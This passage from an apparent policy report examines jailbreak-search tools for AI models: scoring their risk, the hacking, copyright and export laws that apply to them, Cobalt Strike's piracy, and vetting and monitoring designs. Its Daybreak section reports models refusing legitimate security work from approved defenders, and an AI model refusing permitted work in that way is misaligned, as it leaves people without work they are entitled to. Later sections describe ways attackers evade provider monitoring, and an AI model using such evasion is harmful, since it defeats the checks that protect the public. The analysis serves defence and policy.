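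A public search tool also raises the discoverability scores of the jailbreaks it can find. A secret jailbreak normally scores low, but Anthropic gives the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. A secret jailbreak comes close to that if a public tool can find an equivalent for about $58. An assessor who did not know about the tool would score the jailbreak too low.

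The scales also don't account for what happens after a repair. By the calculation in section 3, a random search that contains 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 finds the first for about $57 on average. If the developer learned of ten of them and blocked exactly those ten, 53 would remain and the average would rise to about $68. Each blocked jailbreak would then score zero on the scales, but breaking the model would cost only about $11 more.

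A developer that used the ten examples to block the underlying techniques would do much better, and the rising cost of finding another jailbreak would show it. The useful measurement for a tool is therefore the cost of finding the next working jailbreak in a current, well-defended model, before and after the developer responds. Near-duplicates should count only once, as in FAR.AI's stricter estimate. The figure would need updating with each important model release.

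This measurement could also help determine when to publish a powerful new tool. Its makers could first give it to the affected developers, as finders do with a single jailbreak, so that they can run it and train their models against the jailbreaks it finds. The embargo could end when the tool no longer makes jailbreaks of those models much cheaper to find than existing public tools do, or at a fixed date if a developer makes no effort to defend against it. A tool that only recombines old tricks would meet the first condition immediately for the best-defended models. The Institute's attack would probably have to wait longer, because better classifiers alone may not stop it.

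Severity scales measure only harm, so even a good score for tools would leave out their benefit to defenders. A toolkit's ability to find hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 is alarming, but it is also why SpaceXAI should be running the toolkit. The small companies that depend most on shared tools are also the least likely to get a private copy by asking for one.

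## What does existing law say about building, sharing and using these tools?

Anyone who runs or publishes a jailbreak-search tool is already subject to laws on hacking, copyright, contract and exports. Most of these laws predate today's language models. How the hacking laws apply depends largely on whether getting a forbidden answer out of a model counts as breaking into it.

### Laws against hacking tools

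Britain has a specific offence for hacking tools. Parliament created it through the Police and Justice Act 2006, which added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The section now sits among that Act's computer misuse offences, and makes it a crime to:

- make, adapt, supply or offer an "article", intending that someone use it to commit or assist one of the main hacking offences;
- supply or offer an article, believing that someone is likely to use it that way;
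- obtain an article in order to use it that way or to pass it on for such use.

Under section 3A, an article can be a program or electronic data, so a list of prompts could qualify, not just code. The main hacking offences are gaining unauthorised access, impairing a computer without authority, and causing serious damage by an unauthorised act. The maximum sentence under section 3A is two years.

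The second offence worries people who publish dual-use tools because it requires only a belief about what others will probably do, and anyone who publishes a popular attack framework knows that some criminals will download it. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) mentions commentators who thought the law might even cover web browsers.

After lobbying by the security industry, prosecutors received guidance that narrowed the offence in practice. According to Virus Bulletin, prosecutors should be able to show that the tool's author developed it primarily, deliberately and solely to commit computer crime. The statute contains no "sole purpose" test, and a court would not have to apply one. A news report republished by the Computer Crime Research Center lists other factors, including whether the tool has a legitimate purpose, how many people have installed it, and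 whether its author gave it to a "closed and vetted list" of professionals or posted it openly.

Microsoft's PyRIT would do well on the tests of purpose and number of users but badly on vetting, because anyone can download it. Prosecutors were also supposed to ask whether a tool was sold commercially through legitimate channels. A commenter on *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, called this test mindbogglingly stupid because so much security software is open source. In later guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service still reminds prosecutors that some programs have both legitimate and criminal uses.

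In practice, it is much easier to prosecute someone whose customers are criminals. In 2018 a British court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years. He had run a website where malware authors could check whether antivirus products would detect their files, and had sold software to disguise those files. A jailbreak-search tool also tests whether an attack gets past a filter, but a university group that publishes one for research would be much harder to prosecute than someone who sells to criminals.

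Germany's equivalent, section 202c of the Criminal Code, dates from 2007. It punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Security professionals feared that this covered their ordinary tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from a security company's manager, a lecturer and a Linux user, because the offence did not cover what they were doing. The court held that being suitable for these crimes is not enough. A program must have been written or altered to commit them, and that purpose must be outwardly visible, for instance in its design or marketing. Someone who obtains real malware to test a client's system with the client's permission lacks the intent the offence requires.

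Other EU countries have a similar offence because a directive requires one. The directive, as quoted in the official notes to section 42 of Britain's Serious Crime Act 2015, covers tools that someone makes or distributes "without right" and with the intention that they be used for computer crime.

The United States has no general offence of making a hacking tool. Its main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes unauthorised access and damage, and a few related acts, such as trafficking in passwords to defraud. So prosecutors usually have to charge a toolmaker with conspiracy or with helping someone else's crime. Taylor Huddleston, for example, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and sold it on a hacking forum. He received 33 months in prison in 2018 after admitting that he had intended to help buyers break into computers.

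### Does a jailbreak count as unauthorised access?

The tool offences in Britain and Germany depend on other computer crimes, so they cover a jailbreak-search tool only if a jailbreak is such a crime or helps someone commit one. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is.

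A jailbreak easily meets the first element, because it makes the host's computers run the model and return text. Authorisation is harder to decide, because the user has permission to send prompts to the model but the host has forbidden this kind of prompt.

Prosecutors could use a 2006 British case to argue that consent to receiving prompts does not extend to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. David Lennon, a teenager, had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving email, but not to a flood of messages meant to disrupt the server. But Lennon was prosecuted for impairing a computer, and a jailbreak normally leaves the host's computers working as before.

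In the United States, the leading case is *Van Buren* (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to search for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers obtaining information from parts of a computer that are closed to the user, not misusing information that is open to them. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

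An ordinary jailbreak fits both countries' laws poorly, although a prosecutor could make an arguable case. A refusal somewhat resembles an access control, since it is a technical measure that stops the user from getting something. But the model writes the forbidden answer only when it receives the prompt, so the refusal isn't protecting a stored answer, and the user never gets into the parameters or another customer's files.

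Anti-hacking law fits some related acts better. One is extracting confidential data or a company's hidden instructions to its model. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a rival of this in a February 2025 lawsuit that included a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Another is tricking an AI agent into using its access to someone else's email or files.

Opening new accounts after a ban is also risky. In 2016 a US appeals court found that Power Ventures, a social-media company, had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after being told to stop. A researcher whose tool moves to a new account whenever the host closes the last one would struggle to claim permission. Switching accounts would also look bad to a British prosecutor. CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* notes that the public-interest factors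 for prosecution include steps to conceal or disguise one's identity.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as work to test, investigate or correct a security flaw while avoiding harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a "security flaw", since Transluce and Google treat jailbreaks differently. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants a legal defence for British researchers, says in *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* that the British guidance is considerably vaguer than the American policy.

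### The ban on circumvention

American copyright law has a separate ban aimed at the copying of films, music and software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it prohibits trafficking in circumvention tools. A tool falls under the trafficking ban if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the seller markets it for that purpose.

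Unlike section 3A, these tests don't require the supplier to intend or expect a crime. The ban could therefore apply to publishers of jailbreak-search tools, which are openly made to defeat safeguards, if safeguards count as access controls. They may not, because a safeguard usually controls what the model will write, and the customer already has access to the model as a service. New text written by a model may also not be a copyrighted work, because American copyright requires a human author. The ban is more likely to matter when someone uses a jailbreak to extract a copyrighted text, or breaks a login system or a lock on the software itself.

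Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain kinds of circumvention from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover red-teaming for other harms too. The Justice Department's computer-crime section backed the request. The Librarian refused it on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not solve them.

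The reasoning behind the refusal suggests that much AI red-teaming doesn't violate section 1201, though it isn't a ruling that every method is lawful. The next exemptions are due in October 2027. Even a successful request would protect only the person who circumvents, because the Librarian can't grant exemptions from the trafficking ban. Distributing a tool could therefore remain illegal even if researchers were allowed to use it.

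### Terms of service and safe harbours

Contract terms are the more immediate problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave pointed out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. A developer can close the account without first persuading a prosecutor or a judge.

In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account and then its replacements. An account ban can end a study of a hosted model halfway through, and may cut the researcher off from a service they need for other work.

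In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers make two promises. The legal promise would be not to sue people who do good-faith safety research under agreed rules. The technical promise would be not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them an independent way to appeal. Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue can still end the research by closing an account.

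OpenAI and Anthropic promise legal protection to people who report ordinary security flaws under their disclosure policies, but it is unclear how far these promises cover jailbreaks. The two companies' jailbreak programmes, described in section 6, give the clearest permission, but of these only Anthropic's cyber channel is open to anyone. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't accept jailbreaks through any security-reporting programme, so a safe-harbour clause in such a programme probably wouldn't protect someone who finds a jailbreak.

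Permission from one company also covers only its own service. Testing four companies' models with a search tool requires permission from all four, and one of them may not want a comparison published.

### When the test is itself an export

Even if a jailbreak-search tool is not itself subject to export controls, the answers it obtains from a model may be, because they may contain controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that American rules define controlled technical information by its content and function. An explanation of how to make a listed item can therefore need an export licence whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

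The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, tested models from four leading US developers using straightforward questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled in at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The Institute didn't build anything to check the answers, so the test doesn't show whether the information would work.

Red-teaming makes such answers more likely because testers try to get the most dangerous help a model can give. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel describe the consequences for tests on biological weapons in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025). Under the rule on foreign nationals, an American tester who shows a controlled answer to a British colleague in the same California office is exporting it to Britain. The exemption for published information doesn't cover a confidential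 test report.

The burden depends on which rules apply:

- The Commerce Department's rules cover dual-use items, including know-how for producing some pathogens and toxins. Sharing much of this with people from the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons, requires no licence.
- The State Department's rules cover military items, including biological agents that someone has modified for military use. Nearly every transfer to a foreign national needs authorisation, even if that person is British, Canadian or Australian.

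Bloomfield and colleagues say that a first authorisation can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests within weeks. An authorisation can cover repeated transfers to named people for several years, which helps a permanent team much more than an outside researcher who joins for one project. Another rule bars Americans from assisting biological-weapons work anywhere in the world. The three lawyers think it should not apply to a tester who gets a model to describe such work, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm this.

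OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose the narrower step of exempting approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

Lawyers from the Law Reform Institute contributed to both articles, so they are not independent assessments. Neither article cites a case in which officials penalised a tester. The legal risk seems real, but the articles are better evidence of uncertainty and delay than of enforcement.

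Export law also gives developers a reason to test. Just Security argues that the company hosting the model is probably the exporter when a foreign user obtains controlled information. Civil liability is strict, so the company couldn't escape it just because the user had jailbroken the model. If this is right, a developer that skips red-teaming to avoid export-law problems may face larger ones after release.

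### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 is the nearest existing example of a ban on an AI tool with an exception for testing. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. Possessing, supplying or offering such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. The Act has parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

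The offence targets people who train or adjust ordinary image models to produce abuse images, and sometimes sell the results. It was already illegal to make the images, but not to possess a model adapted to make them. The UK Government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (2026) says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. Making or supplying purported intimate image generators, which are tools for producing fake intimate images of people, is a separate offence.

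Under section 72, the prosecution has to show that someone made or adapted the thing for the forbidden use, but it does not generally have to show that the maker intended anyone to commit a crime. People charged with possessing or supplying it have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Other defences cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

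This wording could cover some jailbreak-search tools. A general framework such as PyRIT would not normally be covered, because its makers did not design it for this use. But if someone adds requests for abuse images and a scorer that rewards a model for producing them, they have arguably adapted it to facilitate creating such images, even if their purpose is to test a safeguard. The defence for preventing crime might apply, but the tester would have to prove it in court.

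Testers also risk committing the older offences of making and possessing illegal images, because a successful attack would create one. In its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the UK Government said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tried to check whether a model could produce such images.

Sections 111 and 112 are meant to solve this. The Secretary of State can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including the new one. Testers can examine whether a technology was built for prohibited material or could be used for it. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaching them an offence punishable by a fine, allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and provide for fees to recover costs.

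DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised the House of Lords rigorous oversight and mandatory operational safeguards. Both houses must approve the regulations, but the memorandum says individual authorisations will not go through Parliament.

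The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to law firm Osborne Clarke's review *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The power to authorise testers came into force on 29 June, but it doesn't protect any tester until the Secretary of State makes regulations and grants an authorisation. Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law, and the official text still marked it as prospective on 25 August.

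The ban is easier to justify than a general ban on jailbreak-search tools. The images are illegal for almost everyone to make or possess, so a model adapted to produce them has hardly any lawful use except testing, but a tool that gets a model to explain a software flaw may help the person who has to repair it. The testing power also removes a barrier that criminal law had created. For most other jailbreaks, obtaining the answer is not a comparable offence, so requiring authorisation would add a barrier.

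### The American state laws

American states have approached AI risk by regulating the developers of large models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) surveyed ten bills in seven states. By August, four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They generally require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents.

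None of the ten bills creates an offence for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for people who use a leading model in authorised security research. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for such researchers, expects the bills to affect them indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request about security. Most of the bills give the developer no reason to check whether the user has permission to test the system.

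The Michigan bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which doesn't distinguish criminals from contracted penetration testers. California and several other states use a narrower description, of a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but an automated scanner on an authorised job might still fit it. Only Connecticut includes authorisation in its definition, so an authorised test does not count as a cyberattack there.

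These definitions apply only to disasters. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary penetration test causes. Disclose.io replies that developers will comply by restricting any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster. This is plausible, but Disclose.io presents it as an inference. Developers were already refusing these requests before the bills existed, so it would be hard to tell how many refusals the new laws had caused.

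For jailbreak-search tools, this would mostly affect people who use a leading model to write or improve attacks. The survey doesn't address researchers who attack the leading model itself.

### A British researcher and an American model

Suppose a researcher at a British university builds a jailbreak-search tool and runs it from a paid account against a chatbot hosted in the United States. The tool sends 30,000 prompts asking for help with malware and nerve agents, and finds five jailbreaks. The researcher reports them to the chatbot's developer, waits two months, and posts the code without the prompts or answers.

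The researcher's first risk is losing the account, because testing without the developer's agreement breaks its terms and 30,000 suspicious prompts are easy to notice. If the developer closes the account, the researcher should stop and ask for permission. Carrying on through a colleague's account would make a weak case of unauthorised access much stronger in both countries. The British Act can apply to someone who acts from Britain even if the computers are abroad, and the American one protects computers in the United States from people overseas.

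Posting the code could be an offence under section 3A. A prosecutor would have to show that the researcher intended the tool to be used for computer crime or believed that such use was likely. If jailbreaking isn't itself a crime, the prosecutor would have to show that the researcher intended, or thought it likely, that strangers would use the tool to get malware and then use the malware to break into computers. A researcher who knows that this could happen doesn't necessarily believe that it is likely. The report to the developer and the decision to withhold the prompts would be useful evidence of the researcher's purpose.

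The 2008 guidance for prosecutors implies that it is safer for the researcher to share the code only with vetted colleagues. But if the tool were on an export-control list, posting it for everyone would be safer because of the public-domain exemption. A criminal lawyer and an export lawyer could therefore give the researcher opposite advice.

In the United States, Justice Department policy would probably discourage federal prosecution if officials accepted that the jailbreaks were security flaws. The developer could still sue, perhaps for breach of contract. Anyone claiming that the researcher had trafficked in a circumvention tool would first have to show that the safeguards controlled access to a copyrighted work.

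The saved answers may be a bigger problem than the code. If one contains controlled information about nerve agents, the American host is probably responsible for exporting it to Britain, but the researcher could need permission to send it to a colleague in another country. British terrorism law also makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019 the law has listed academic research as one such excuse. The researcher would be wise to record the purpose of the test beforehand, keep the answers on a secure machine and delete any the study doesn't need.

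All of this assumes that the researcher is using the tool to elicit text about malware and weapons. A researcher testing whether an image model would produce child abuse images could commit a serious crime with the first successful attempt, and would therefore need legal protection before sending any prompts.

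## Would licences or vetted access keep these tools from attackers?

Sellers of penetration-testing software have vetted customers for years, but criminals pirated one such product, Cobalt Strike, on a large scale. Testers use it once they are inside a client's network, to imitate what a skilled intruder would do next. It installs a small program called Beacon on a computer, and the tester sends Beacon instructions through a command-and-control server elsewhere on the internet.

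### How criminals got Cobalt Strike

Strategic Cyber began selling Cobalt Strike in 2012. It knew the software could do harm, so it vetted buyers and charged high fees, according to Recorded Future's *Out of the Blue* (2019). But it also offered a trial version for immediate download. Criminals and state hackers disabled the trial's restrictions on use, and unauthorised copies appeared on dark-web markets.

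Britain's National Crime Agency says pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a legal security-testing tool, became known from the mid-2010s as the "go-to" intrusion tool. The legal version comes with training guides and videos, so a criminal with a pirated copy needed little skill or money. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service and hijacked more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft reports that hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. Some people using these copies were acting for governments, including those of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*.

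The security company Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to act against servers used by criminals. They could notify internet providers and national response teams, which would help take the servers offline. The case included copyright claims because the criminals were running altered copies of Fortra's and Microsoft's code. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, expected the action to strain the criminals' resources but not stop them (Health-ISAC's *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals*).

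Police forces joined in during the last week of June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation. According to the National Crime Agency, they and their private partners targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and had taken down 593 by the end of the week.

By early 2025, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen 80% in two years, according to Fortra's *Update: Stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike*. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. The average time from detecting a server to taking it down was now under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* repeated the 80% figure, but it comes from Fortra, which did not explain how it counted the copies.

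Later data suggest a smaller change. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts the command-and-control servers of many attack tools. Cobalt Strike accounted for about two thirds of them in 2024 and a little over half in 2025. Part of that drop in share came from Recorded Future tracking more tools, and the company says Cobalt Strike detections fell slightly. It also warns that its new detection methods make years hard to compare.

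The two companies' figures don't necessarily conflict. Fortra counted unauthorised copies from 2023 to 2025, while Recorded Future counted all servers, including those of paying customers, and compared only 2024 with 2025. Most of the fall in unauthorised copies may have come early in the period Fortra measured. Fortra may also have missed some copies that criminals built from Cobalt Strike's leaked source code.

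Server counts are a rough guide to crime. In *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* (December 2025), Censys described a sharp, brief rise in Cobalt Strike servers on the networks of one newly established organisation, but didn't accuse it of malicious intent. Cobalt Strike was still among the ten leading malware families in the first half of 2026, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends*.

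Vetting failed to keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, but selling it under licence made illegal copies easier to find and act against. Its seller, Fortra, could say which copies were illegal and had a copyright to enforce. Only customers received updates, so old pirated versions kept small quirks that researchers could use to recognise the servers running them. Nobody could bring the same copyright case over Metasploit, because its open-source licence lets anyone run it.

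### Attackers' use of openly published tools

Many other attack tools never had vetted buyers because their authors released them publicly. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the company Intezer, tried to measure how widely attackers had adopted them. People had argued for years about whether publishing such tools was responsible, but Litvak (2020, *VB2020*) found very little evidence for either side.

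Litvak's method looked for the traces that programmers leave when they reuse code. The same source code can compile to different machine code depending on the settings, so he compiled each tool in many configurations and collected the resulting patterns. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples (Litvak, in *The OST map*). A match in a sample already attributed to a group linked that group to the tool. The Daily Swig (2020) reports that Intezer checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports.

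Attackers at every skill level used open tools. The most popular were remote-access tools and libraries for running code inside another program's memory. The least skilled groups pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the tools. The most sophisticated users, many working for states, built the tools into their own systems or used them subtly.

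States also used public tools to hide their involvement. The group known as Turla had spent two years using Metasploit for its first step into a network. If the attempt failed, defenders found only traces of a program anyone could have run.

The study could find code only in samples that someone had caught. Intezer's *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020) says security companies rarely document the libraries hidden inside larger malicious programs, because they are hard to identify. A map of which groups use which tools also doesn't count attacks or measure how much the tools contributed to them. Intezer found that references to open tools were rising steadily, but some of the rise could reflect better reporting.

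Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits were also missing. He doubted that full-featured remote-access tools did much good, since they "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion". But his own work shows one benefit, which is that attackers who borrow public code are easier to recognise than those who write their own. By searching for a popular public library, Intezer found many samples from the Lazarus group that antivirus products had almost entirely missed.

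### What these cases can't show about cause

Attackers used these tools, but neither case shows how many attacks would have failed or never started without them. A ransomware gang without Cobalt Strike could have used Metasploit instead. But Strategic Cyber's vetting may also have turned away many people who never found a cracked copy and so would not appear in any of the data.

The crackdown's effect on attacks is just as hard to judge. Unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike fell by 80%, but attacks may have fallen by less because criminals could switch tools. In October 2025 a growing number of attackers, some tied to Russian ransomware gangs, were using AdaptixC2, a free framework for the same kind of work (The Hacker News' *Russian Ransomware Gangs Weaponize Open-Source AdaptixC2 for Advanced Attacks* (2025)). Some may have switched because pirated Cobalt Strike had become less reliable,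 and others because they preferred AdaptixC2.

Comparing Cobalt Strike, the vetted tool, with the open ones doesn't isolate the effect of vetting, because the tools differ in other ways too. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's popularity partly to its ease of use and wide range of functions. Better evidence would come from following similar attackers before and after they lost a tool with no close substitute. The takedowns of June 2024 were a chance to try this, but the published results give only the number of servers removed, with no estimate of attacks prevented.

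Takedowns would also work poorly against jailbreak-search tools. Cobalt Strike needs a server that stays online, so researchers can find it and an internet provider can shut it down. A jailbreak-search tool can run on the attacker's own computer and send ordinary-looking messages to a model. Usually the only outsider who could notice is the company that hosts the model.

### Five designs

Governments and companies could try to keep jailbreak-search tools from attackers in at least five ways.

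| Design | Whom it binds | How attackers evade it | What it costs defenders | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted sale | The seller and its customers | Cracked or stolen copies; free substitutes | Fees, delays, exclusion of some independent testers | The seller, then the courts |
| Restricted code repositories | People who publish on participating sites | Existing copies; other sites; rebuilding from a paper | Loss of free tools and repeatable research | The sites |
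| Export listing | Exporters in countries that adopt it | Published code; domestic suppliers; self-written tools | Licences for private tools sent abroad | Export authorities |
| Licensed testers | Testers within the country's reach | Unlicensed use, at home or abroad | Paperwork; exclusion of newcomers | A licensing body and the police |
| Controls at the model provider | Everyone who uses the hosted model | False or stolen accounts; open-weight models | Refusals, identity checks, less privacy | The provider |

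Vetted sale suits tools that have never been public. A seller could avoid Cobalt Strike's problem by not handing out a trial version that people can crack. It could go further and run the tool on its own servers, so that customers never hold a copy. OpenAI could give outside testers this kind of access to GPT-Red, its trained attacker model, without releasing the parameters. But if someone stole the parameters, OpenAI could not get them back, and a court order against the thief's copies would be hard to enforce abroad. Vetted sale would not keep PyRIT or garak from attackers, because anyone can already download them.

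A code-hosting site could remove jailbreak-search tools or make users identify themselves before downloading them. Either step would come too late for the popular frameworks. Their licences also let any registered user repost the code elsewhere, so a single download would be enough to bypass the identity check. The site's staff would also have to decide whether a general prompt optimiser counts as a jailbreak-search tool, and would probably make many mistakes. Restrictions would be most useful for new, powerful code, but its developers can already share it selectively, as MLCommons does with approved auditors. Wider removal would hurt small companies most.

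An export listing would bind companies that sell privately across borders. Microsoft notes that Cobalt Strike's customers must comply with export controls, but people who download pirated copies bypass them. An attacker in the same country as the supplier wouldn't need an export licence. If the listing kept the Wassenaar exemptions, it also wouldn't cover published code or know-how shared to fix a flaw. Much of the paperwork would then fall on defenders who send private test tools abroad.

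A licensing scheme would allow only approved testers to run jailbreak-search tools. Britain's scheme for authorising testers of abuse-image generators relies on an existing ban, but general licensing would first require a new ban on running the tools without approval. Police would be unlikely to discover someone running a tool at home unless the model's host reported it.

Licensing would put a considerable burden on newcomers. Many entrants in Gray Swan's contests probably have no professional qualification to show a licensing body. Litvak reports the argument that open attack tools bring new people into an industry short of trained staff. A contest organiser could hold one licence for all its entrants, but people learning on their own would still lack access.

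A voluntary licence would do less damage. Testers who registered could receive legal protection and accounts that the host agreed not to ban, and unregistered research would stay lawful. The licence wouldn't keep the tools from anyone, but it would help hosts tell testers from attackers.

### Identity checks and monitoring at the provider

The company that hosts a model can respond to a jailbreak search without knowing which tool produced it or whether the attacker had just written that tool. *Know your customer* rules require banks to check who their customers are, to make money laundering harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests similar checks for people who want access to dual-use capabilities, and penalties for users who jailbreak the model or let unapproved people use their accounts.

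*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how vetted access could work within a single model. The provider sorts sensitive topics into categories and sets a check for each. In biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing might need proof of identity, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses might need a biosafety certificate. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up the user's credentials. It can then answer, keep a more detailed log, or refuse and name the missing credential.

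The best argument for vetted access applies to requests the provider already refuses. Users who can prove who they are gain a way to get an answer, and those who prefer not to are no worse off. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. Based on Anthropic's usage data, even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% or so of queries.

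Extending the checks to questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify, because some legitimate users would lose access. But it would stop attackers from splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and asking them anonymously. Wybitul acknowledges that linking requests to real names creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could also be excluded, so he proposes approving them manually in the meantime.

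The system has to recognise a restricted topic before it can ask for credentials, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may also get past the credential check. Wybitul notes that the systems monitoring a model are sometimes less capable than the model. He proposes storing each kind of restricted knowledge in a separate part of the model and unlocking it only for approved users, but this design is still theoretical.

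Identity checks are more useful when combined with monitoring across many queries, because a banned attacker then has to find another identity. Suppose a search needs $N$ queries, the host flags a fraction $f$ of them and closes an account after $k$ flags, and a replacement account costs the attacker $a$. The extra cost is roughly

$$C = \frac{Nf}{k}\,a.$$

The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, which cost $330. Suppose the host had flagged half of them and closed each account after 100 flags. The attacker would have needed about 3,300 accounts. At $50 each, those would have cost about $165,000, or 500 times as much as the queries. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how monitoring can make a long search more expensive.

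Monitoring adds less to the cost of a short search. FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5 imply about 16 random attacks before the first success. Testing each one on 40 prompts and using another 100 to confirm the result would take roughly 740 prompts. Under the same assumptions, the attacker would need four accounts, costing $200 in total. Monitoring therefore adds most to the cost of attacking models that already have strong safeguards, and it can't make up for weak ones.

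Attackers would adapt, for instance by developing a jailbreak on a downloaded model and sending only the finished prompt to the hosted one, or by buying hacked accounts with a history of normal use. The host can look for accounts that share payment details or send similar prompts, but that means inspecting and keeping more data about everyone. If it instead closes accounts after fewer flags, more malware analysts will lose theirs. A strict limit therefore needs a working exemption for approved defenders.

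### How vetted access has worked for defenders

OpenAI's Daybreak programme shows that identifying defenders is not enough. When OpenAI expanded the programme in August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red added models OpenAI trains specially for security work. OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login system, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

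| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted users | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Even the earlier model built for vetted users left more than two fifths of them undone, and OpenAI says security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Some refusals were reasonable, though. One test prompt asked for a program to decrypt the cookies in a Mac user's browser, which a thief would also want. The figures measure how much work an approved tester couldn't get done. The latest model seems to have removed most of that obstacle for organisations admitted to the top tier.

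Under OpenAI's access rules, individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, though a few have it as an exception. A contract doesn't guarantee approval. Blue users get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. An independent researcher may therefore pass an identity check and still be unable to get access to the most useful model.

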